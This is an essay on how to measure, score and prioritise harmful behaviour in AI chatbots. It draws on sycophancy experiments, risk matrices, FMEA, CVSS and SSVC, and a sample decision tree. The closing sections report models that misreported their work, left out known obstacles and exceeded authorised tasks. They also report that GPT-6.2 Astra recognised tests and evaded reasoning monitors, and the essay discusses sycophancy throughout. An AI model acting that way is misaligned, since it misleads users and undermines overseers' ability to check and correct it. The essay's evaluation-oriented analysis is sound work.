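*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, published in the peer-reviewed journal Science in March 2026) tested whether sycophantic advice makes people less willing to repair a conflict. In two experiments, people imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In a third, people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants then rated how right they felt and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise make amends. The table shows the difference sycophancy made to these ratings on a seven-point scale.

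| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The live chat is closest to ordinary use. Its effect on making amends is a third to a half of the effect in the other experiments, but still a 10% reduction after one conversation. Participants also trusted the sycophantic replies 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to come back for advice. A company that judged its chatbot by return visits would therefore see an improvement.

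These are mostly intentions, which people don't always act on. Cheng and colleagues found an apology or admission of fault in 75% of the letters that the nonsycophantic group wrote to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% in the sycophantic group. Chatbot advice also seems to influence behavior outside experiments. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

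Cheng and colleagues' experiments probably make sycophancy look worse than it would against a neutral chatbot. Their nonsycophantic replies disapproved of what the person had done, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize. They had no neutral group because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot in an experiment with 1,099 people, and found that one sycophantic conversation made people no more likely to blame the other person and no worse at taking that person's perspective. Both results can be right, because blame and perspective-taking are different outcomes from willingness to make amends. But a developer that replaces a sycophantic model with a neutral one probably won't get the full gain that Cheng and colleagues measured.

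Both teams found effects across ordinary users. In the three-week experiment, people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI advice were not noticeably more affected than others. Severe harm from sycophancy probably mainly affects susceptible users, but these smaller effects may reach almost anyone who asks for advice. They can also reach people who have never used a chatbot, such as the friend who doesn't get an apology.

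A small average effect can also push some people over a threshold. Suppose satisfaction with social life follows a bell curve, and the least satisfied 5% of people are lonely enough to need help. If everyone's satisfaction fell by 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the share below the old threshold would rise from 5% to about 7.4%, or 2.4 million more people among 100 million users. The real number could be much lower, for instance if people who were already lonely were less affected than others, which the average alone can't show.

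### Ten grave harms or ten million slight ones

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and two flaws. One flaw leads to the death or permanent disability of 10 users. The other slightly misleads 10 million users, each of whom makes a somewhat worse decision, such as paying a little too much for a phone contract. The developer can fix only one this month.

Let *w* be the number of slight harms that count as much as one grave harm. The first flaw then totals 10 × *w*, and the second totals 10 million.

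| Slight harms equal to one grave harm (*w*) | Total for the grave flaw | Total for the slight flaw | Fix first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 million | Slight flaw |
| 1 million | 10 million | 10 million | Tie |
| 100 million | 1 billion | 10 million | Grave flaw |

Better measurement would improve the two counts, but it can't supply *w*. A researcher could survey the public on how many overpriced phone contracts are as bad as one death, much as health researchers use surveys to compare the burden of different illnesses. But a survey only shows what people think the weight should be. Somebody still has to decide whose answers to use and whether to follow them.

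Scoring systems can also contain weights that the people who use them never notice. The EU grid for consumer goods, for example, combines the grade of an injury with its probability. The grave flaw affects one user in 10 million, which is Low even for a fatal injury. If being misled counted as the mildest injury, the slight flaw would be Medium at one user in 10, so the developer would fix it first. A fatal injury reaches Medium at a probability of one in a million and the mildest injury at one in 100, so at that level one death counts as much as 10,000 of the mildest injuries. The mildest injuries can never be Serious, however common they are.

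One argument for adding up harms is that every harmed person should count, including those harmed only slightly. If a developer always fixed grave flaws first, it might never get to the slight ones, because a product with 100 million users will probably always have some rare but grave flaw. Its users could then be left with hundreds of small flaws that together made their lives noticeably worse.

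Adding up harm across users also matches how people treat their own risks. A user who knew nothing else would face a one in 10 chance of being slightly misled and a one in 10 million chance of grave harm. People accept a risk about as small as the second when they drive a few miles to save some money, so many might prefer that the developer fix the flaw that slightly misleads users.

This argument fails if the same people bear most of the grave risk. If all 10 victims come from a group of 100,000 users with eating disorders, each person in that group faces a risk of one in 10,000, and everyone else faces none. The people in the group have not agreed to that risk so that others can have cheaper phone contracts.

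The argument for ranking grave harm first starts from the fact that no one person bears the total loss. Each of the 10 million misled users has lost a little money and can switch contracts next year. Someone who has died can't recover, and 10 million small savings don't compensate the family. On this view, the developer should compare the worst-affected person's loss under each flaw, and consider the number of people only when those losses are similar.

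Large totals of slight harm are also hard to trust in practice, because small effects are hard to measure and multiplying one by 10 million multiplies the error too. The first version of Fang and colleagues' paper reported small effects that were not significant in the revised version. Anyone who had multiplied those effects by ChatGPT's user numbers would have produced a large total based on weak evidence. Rare and grave harms are hard to count too, but a single confirmed death at least shows that the harm is real.

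A strict rule that puts grave harm first would require a developer to prevent one death before preventing 10 million serious but temporary illnesses. The developer would also have to define where grave harm begins, and two injuries of almost equal severity could get very different priorities if they fell on opposite sides of that line.

A compromise is to let lesser harms outweigh a grave one only if they are serious enough to be comparable. Ten million people losing a year's wages might then outweigh 10 deaths, but no number of overpraised jokes would. This seems closer to most people's judgment than either simple rule, although somebody still has to decide which harms are comparable.

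### Many people misled in the same direction

Adding up individual harms misses some effects. Suppose the 101 members of an assembly vote on whether a bridge is safe, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because their mistakes partly cancel out. If they all follow the same chatbot's answer, and the chatbot is also right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time, even though each member is as accurate as before.

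False beliefs can also hurt people who don't hold them. Suppose a chatbot tells thousands of customers that a sound bank is about to fail. A customer who moves their savings elsewhere loses almost nothing, so a reviewer would rate the harm to each customer as slight. If enough customers withdraw their money at once, the bank may really fail, and customers who never used the chatbot may suffer. FLARE-AI's separate rating for societal severity could record such a harm, but the reporter would have to look beyond a single conversation to recognize it.

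Sycophancy may be less likely than other flaws to spread one error across many users, because a model that agrees with everyone reinforces different beliefs in different people. It would be more likely to harden existing disagreements. The exception is a false belief that many users already share, such as a popular rumor, which a sycophantic model would confirm for all of them.

A model can also move people toward the same view without stating it as fact. Kirk and colleagues found that participants who used a warm version of the Llama model for a month scored about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale of belief that AI is conscious than those who used a cold version. A single conversation had no detectable effect. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious, and changing one's mind on the question doesn't obviously harm anyone. But if a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users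 had the same effect, it could shift public debate about AI rights without anyone intending it.

To detect errors that push many users the same way, testers have to record the direction of a model's errors as well as their number. For example, two models may each mislead 10% of the people who ask about a coming election. If one makes scattered mistakes about both candidates and the other always favors the same candidate, only the second is likely to change the result.

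## Combining the parts: a score, a profile or a decision

A developer may know how often a chatbot misbehaves, whom it reaches, in what setting and for how long, and still have a manager who wants one number. Ordinary multiplication can do part of the work. Suppose a chatbot has a million users with eating disorders, and each has 20 conversations about food in a year. The model encourages skipping meals in one such conversation in 1,000, and one of these replies in 500 leads to a hospital stay:

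1,000,000 × 20 × 0.001 × 0.002 = 40 hospital stays a year.

The same calculation can account for the setting. If half of these people use the chatbot through a clinic, where a nurse catches nine bad replies out of ten, their share falls from 20 hospital stays to 2, and the total falls to 22.

Harm that builds up is harder to include. Without the nurse, the model gives 20,000 bad replies a year, and the calculation uses the same risk for each. But the chatbot's memory might lead it to give 20 bad replies each to 1,000 people. If one in ten of those people ends up in the hospital, the total is 100, not 40. The developer would need to know how many people receive one, five or 20 bad replies, and how dangerous each of those numbers is.

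With enough data, evaluators can combine frequency, susceptibility, setting and accumulation into one number, as long as it counts only one kind of harm. Adding different kinds of harm, such as hospital stays and overpriced phone contracts, requires a weight for each, and measurement doesn't provide those weights. Many scoring systems leave the weights unstated by grading each harm and then doing arithmetic with the grades.

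### Multiplying grades

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method that engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and decide which to deal with first. In its traditional form, a team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence and for detection, where a 10 for detection means that the team's checks would almost certainly miss the failure. Multiplying the ratings gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. With invented ratings, two flaws in a chatbot might come out like this:

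| Flaw | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages people with eating disorders to fast | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Overpraises weak jokes | 2 | 10 | 3 | 60 |

Few people would call these flaws equally urgent. They get the same product because multiplying counts a severity of 10 as exactly five times as bad as a severity of 2, which nobody has established. The ratings are ordinal, so they rank flaws by severity without measuring how much worse one is than another.

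A team could replace the numbers on such a scale with any others in the same order without losing information. If it changed the top severity grade from 10 to 20, the first flaw would score 120 and the second 60. If it instead kept the 10 and changed the 2 to a 4, the first would score 60 and the second 120. The priorities would reverse even though the facts about the chatbot were the same. Sums and averages of grades have the same problem, which is why OWASP tells users not to average AIVSS scores.

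The occurrence ratings cause a further distortion. A 2 might stand for one conversation in 100,000 and a 10 for one in ten. The second rate is 10,000 times the first, but the formula makes it count for only five times as much. A developer that knows the rates can avoid this error by multiplying by them instead of the ratings.

A team can also make severity suitable for multiplication by defining each grade as, say, ten times as bad as the one below. The resulting single number is legitimate only because the team has decided how many slight harms equal a grave one, but at least everyone can see that decision and argue about it.

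The car industry, a heavy user of FMEA, has moved away from multiplying the three ratings. In 2019 the American and German industry groups AIAG and VDA published a joint handbook that replaced the product with a table, where the team looks up its ratings to find a high, medium or low priority for action. The table still contains judgments about which combinations matter most, but its designers could give severity more weight than the other ratings. A failure rated 10 for severity and 2 for occurrence therefore need not get the same priority as one rated 2 for severity and 10 for occurrence.

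### Errors in risk matrices

A risk matrix, such as the EU grid for consumer goods, is a similar table with two inputs, usually frequency and severity. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the mathematics of these tables in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. One reason is that very different risks share a cell. For example, one row of the EU grid covers probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, so one hazard in that row can be up to about ten times as likely as another.

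Cox also showed that a matrix can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose we could measure both frequency and severity exactly, from 0 to 1, and in a simple matrix each counts as high from 0.5 upward. A flaw gets a Low rating if neither value is high, Medium if one is, and High if both are.

| Flaw | Frequency | Severity | Expected harm (frequency × severity) | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
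| Common and mild | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |
| Moderate on both | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |

Of the two flaws in the table, the one with the lower rating does more harm. More generally, among flaws whose frequency and severity add up to 0.75, every one that this matrix rates Medium does less harm than every one it rates Low, so a manager who used the matrix to rank them would do worse than one who ranked them at random.

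Such reversals are most likely when the more severe hazards are also the rarer ones. Behavioral flaws in released models probably often follow this pattern. Developers are likely to notice a flaw that is both common and severe before release, and nobody spends much time on one that is rare and trivial. The flaws left to score are therefore mostly either common and mild or rare and severe, and matrices rank that mix badly.

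### Why people use crude scores anyway

A security team might accept all of this and still keep its scores, because even an imprecise score can help it choose which reports to read. Suppose the team receives 500 reports a month, ten of which describe grave problems, and has time to read 50 carefully. If it picks 50 at random, it will find one of the ten on average. If a crude score puts seven of the ten in the top 50, it will find seven by reading those instead.

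*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, offers some support for this view. It reviews cases in which people had to predict outcomes such as how well students would do in graduate school. Simple sums of the relevant facts, all weighted equally, often predicted better than experts who studied each case. So the lack of calculated weights doesn't by itself make an equal-weight formula like the one in AIVSS absurd.

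But Dawes's sums worked because each fact was related to the outcome and researchers could check the predictions against what happened. CVSS doesn't meet the first condition when it is used to score behavioral flaws. On the strictest reading, the April 2025 version of GPT-4o scores 0.0, so a team that read the highest-scoring reports first would reach the report on that model last, and would probably reach it sooner by reading in random order.

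Crude scores also suit some decisions better than others. If a score puts reports in slightly the wrong order, a team that works through the whole list loses a few days. The same error can do far more damage when a company uses the score to decide whether to release a model to hundreds of millions of people.

### How far raters agree

Even a well-designed scale needs raters who apply it consistently. Wunder and colleagues (2024) asked 196 CVSS users to rate common types of vulnerability, and the participants disagreed on several metrics. When 59 of them later rated the same vulnerabilities again, 68% gave a different severity rating than they had before. According to the summary in *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), the metrics for attack vector and privileges required were especially prone to error.

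The 68% figure is the share of people who changed a rating, not the share of ratings that changed. If one change was enough to count, someone who rated four vulnerabilities and had a 25% chance of changing each rating would have had a 68% chance of being counted. Individual ratings may have been much more stable than the figure suggests. Still, these were experienced users rating ordinary software flaws with a published manual, and most of them knew about the scoring system's problems but still considered it useful.

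Automated raters might be more consistent. Jafarikhah and colleagues gave six language models the written descriptions of more than 31,000 CVE entries and asked them to rate the eight base metrics of CVSS 3.1. They left out the CVE numbers so that the models could not use them to recall the published ratings. This is a stricter test than the one by Mansour Bahar and Wazan, although a model might still recognize a famous vulnerability from its description. The table compares GPT-5, the best model overall, with a baseline that always picks the most common value.

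| Metric | Always picking the most common value | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | 83.9% correct | 84.7% correct |
| Attack vector | 72.7% | 88.0% |
| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% |
| User interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% |
| Privileges required | 49.5% | 71.6% |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 76.1% |

GPT-5's 84.7% accuracy on attack complexity is barely above the 83.9% a rater would get without reading the descriptions. Its gains on the other metrics are real, but errors accumulate across the six metrics. If those errors were independent, GPT-5 would get all six right for only about 28% of entries. The true share is probably higher, because a vague description can cause several mistakes at once.

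"Correct" here means that a model matched the published rating, which a human analyst chose. Wunder and colleagues' results suggest that the same analyst might have chosen differently a few months later, so some of the model ratings counted as wrong may not be errors.

The models tended to get the same entries wrong, and combining their answers helped only slightly. Jafarikhah and colleagues attribute much of this to descriptions that were ambiguous or left out important context. A report with only the statement that a chatbot "is sycophantic" would be worse than most of these descriptions, since it leaves out how often, toward whom and about what. Adding more human or AI raters can't make up for those missing details.

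The agreement figures discussed so far for AI behavior cover narrower judgments than severity. OpenAI's clinicians judged whether a reply was desirable. They agreed about three times out of four, but if half the replies were desirable, they would have agreed half the time by guessing. The professionals in Kempermann and colleagues' study judged which facts about a user matter for safety. Neither result shows whether two reviewers would give the same disposition the same severity grade. A company could find out by having several reviewers grade the same test results separately, then again a month later.

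### The GPT-4o update as a score and as a profile

A single CVSS score for the April 2025 GPT-4o update could have ranged from 0.0 to 7.5, depending on how the analyst read the definitions. Even if every analyst had agreed on 4.3, OpenAI's managers could not have told from the score whether to withdraw the model that weekend or correct it in the next update, and a clinic could not have told whether its patients were at particular risk.

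A profile keeps the parts separate. The middle column below shows what is publicly known about the update. The last column uses invented results to show what a developer could report after suitable tests.

| Part | GPT-4o update | What tests could add (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | No published figure | Sycophantic in 60 of 3,000 sampled conversations: 2.0%, with a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 2.6% |
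| Harm by user group | Validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive acts; no breakdown by type of user | Most users: poor decisions. Users with eating disorders: possible death, with encouragement to fast in 9 of 150 test conversations (6%, interval about 3% to 11%) |
| Setting | General chatbot that people increasingly used for personal advice; memory sometimes made the effect worse | Rate of 1.6% with memory off and 2.9% with memory on |
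| Duration | At most about five days, from April 24 to 29 | No measured change in users' behavior after five days; longer effects unknown |
| Strength of evidence | Uneasy expert testers, complaints after release, and a press test by someone pretending to be ill | Random sample of real conversations, checked by two reviewers |

Readers can act on the last column. A clinic would use the 6% rather than the 2.0%, and OpenAI's engineers would investigate the memory feature. The intervals also show that the testers know much less about people with eating disorders than about users in general, so that group should come first in the next round of tests.

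The profile also shows what information is missing, because an analyst who doesn't know the rate can write "no published figure". A formula needs a value in every field, so the analyst would have to guess the rate, and the total wouldn't show that it was a guess.

But a profile doesn't rank flaws. If one flaw is worse than another on every line, the order is obvious without weights, but this seldom happens. Leaving aside strength of evidence, the profile has four lines. If they were unrelated, one of two randomly chosen flaws would be worse on all four only one time in eight. The other seven times, somebody has to judge which flaw is worse, and a manager with 200 profiles to rank may well ask for a score again.

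A developer can also abuse the format by choosing flattering lines. It might report the rate for all users in bold type and put the rate for people with eating disorders in an appendix. Agreeing on the lines and user groups before testing would make this harder.

### Decision trees and SSVC

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), introduced by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, produces a recommended action instead of a score. The analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions and follows a decision tree to the recommendation. Different organizations use different trees, since a company that writes a patch faces a different choice from a hospital that has to install it.

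The tree for organizations that run the software has four questions:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Exploitation: are attackers using the weakness? | No evidence of it; a public demonstration exists; yes |
| Exposure: how easily can an attacker reach the system? | Small; controlled; open |
| Automatable: can attackers automate the attack? | No; yes |
| Human impact: what would it do to people's safety and to the organization's work? | Low; medium; high; very high |

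Each of the 72 combinations of answers leads to one of four actions: defer the repair, schedule it with regular maintenance, do it ahead of schedule or do it immediately. The four considerations that CISA adopted in June 2026 closely resemble these questions.

Spring and colleagues suggested that this approach would adapt to machine learning more easily than CVSS, which critics already considered a poor fit for medical devices, robots and industrial control systems. They gave the idea only one sentence, but their example supports it. Their CVSS score for a weakness in image classifiers was 10.0 because the worst case was a car crash. With SSVC, a carmaker and the owner of a holiday-photo app would each answer the question about human impact for their own product instead of sharing one worst case.

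SSVC also defines harm more broadly than the CVSS base score. Its definition of safety includes psychological harm serious enough to need counseling or therapy, which would cover some of the harm sycophancy causes. But its questions about exploitation and automation make no sense without an attacker. A developer could keep the tree for scoring dispositions but would have to replace some of the questions.

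OWASP has begun such work for AI agents. Its draft SSVC trees, which are open to outside contributions, would turn an AIVSS severity band into a decision that suits the organization. Starting from the band is a weakness when the flaw is behavioral. The companion chatbot scored earlier moved from Low to Medium depending on how the analyst understood the word "exploited", and the tree's recommendation would depend on the same interpretation.

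Cox's criticism also applies to trees, because a tree is a risk matrix with more inputs. It still puts very different cases in the same category, and its author still decides which combinations are urgent. The advantage of a tree is that readers can inspect those decisions. A critic can point to one branch and argue that it should end in a different action, whereas a weight of 0.56 in the middle of a formula is much harder to challenge.

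### A small tree for a behavioral flaw

The tree below is an invented example, not part of SSVC or OWASP's draft. It is for a developer deciding what to do about a disposition in a new version of a chatbot.

```
Could the behavior lead to death or lasting injury
in a group that plausibly uses the product?
│
├─ Yes: Is it more common than in the previous version?
│   │
│   ├─ Yes: Can a tested safeguard stop it today?
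│   │   ├─ Yes: Apply the safeguard and retest within a week
│   │   └─ No:  Withhold or withdraw the new version
│   │
│   ├─ Not known: Test before release
│   │             (if already released, restrict and test now)
│   │
│   └─ No: Reduce it in the next update
│
└─ No: Does it appear in more than 1 in 100 conversations?
    ├─ Yes: Reduce it in the next update
    └─ No:  Record it and keep measuring
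```

Before the April 2025 release, OpenAI would have answered yes to the first question, because agreeing with a dangerous plan can lead to someone's death. None of its release tests tracked sycophancy, so its answer to the second would have been "not known", and under the tree it would have had to return the model to testing. Once OpenAI noticed the problem, its only immediate remedy was a new system prompt, which it had little time to test. The tree would then have led to withdrawal, which is what OpenAI chose.

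A developer can use the tree to reach these answers without an exact rate or an explicit weight for grave harm against slight harm. The branches still imply such a weight, because any behavior that could kill takes the upper branch, however rare, while a flaw that costs ten million people a little money can never lead to withdrawal. A developer that disagreed with this weighting would have to redraw the tree.

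The second question compares the new version with the old one because any chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will sometimes agree with a dangerous plan. If the tree required withdrawal after every such reply, no chatbot could stay in use. But this comparison allows slow decline. Suppose sycophancy rises from 1.0% of conversations to 1.2%. In a test of 3,000 conversations, that means 36 cases instead of 30, a difference that could easily be chance. If each of five updates increased the rate by the same proportion, it would reach about 2.5%, and the tests might never have detected the rise. The developer should therefore also compare each version with a fixed older one.

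Disagreement among raters matters more in a decision tree than in a long formula. If two reviewers differ on the first question, one may want to withdraw the model while the other only wants to log the flaw. Such a split is uncomfortable, but the developer can see exactly which question the reviewers need to settle.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because of the model's dispositions. The model was the successor to GPT-6 Astra and could do longer tasks with less supervision. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's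 head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on how it reported its work to users.

Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not name the evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The press accounts contain no severity score, and none seems to be public. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

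OpenAI grades the severity of single actions, as it did in the simulated coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, but the release decision concerned the whole model. OpenAI explained that decision publicly by comparing the new model with the previous version and citing a standard that the new model had not met.

A single score could have hidden the safety concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less prone to "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorized actions. Suppose, with invented grades out of 10, that persistence had risen from 6 to 9 while staying within scope had fallen from 8 to 5. The average would have been 7 for both the old and new models, so anyone using it to decide on release would have seen no difference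 between them.

OpenAI already publishes something close to a profile. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra gives alignment results for each test, with separate sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users and unintended communication between agents. The card also has a section on users under 18, one group that may be more susceptible. It shows where the model is weak, but not how weak the model would have to be for OpenAI to hold back its release.

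OpenAI's review process resembles a decision tree in that the required evidence depends on the setting. According to the November post, a model moves from research to employee use to public release, and needs a safety review before each move. During research, the company relies heavily on sealed test environments and monitoring. As the model gains access to real systems, more depends on its own behavior. A tendency to exceed instructions could therefore be tolerable during research but rule out public release.

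For its next release, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, 2026. It covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to its summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In a profile, these last two findings would belong under strength of evidence, because they make the reassuring results elsewhere less reliable. thezvi argues that similar scores on alignment tests mean that OpenAI is losing ground.

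OpenAI thus withheld one model partly because of how it reported its work and, less than two months later, released two that had become worse in a similar respect. The decisions may be consistent, since GPT-6.2 may be far more honest than GPT-6.1 was, and leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misreporting an action. But OpenAI has not published GPT-6.1's results on the two evaluations, so nobody outside the company can check. If it published a threshold for each test before running it, readers of the next system card could see which thresholds the model had met.
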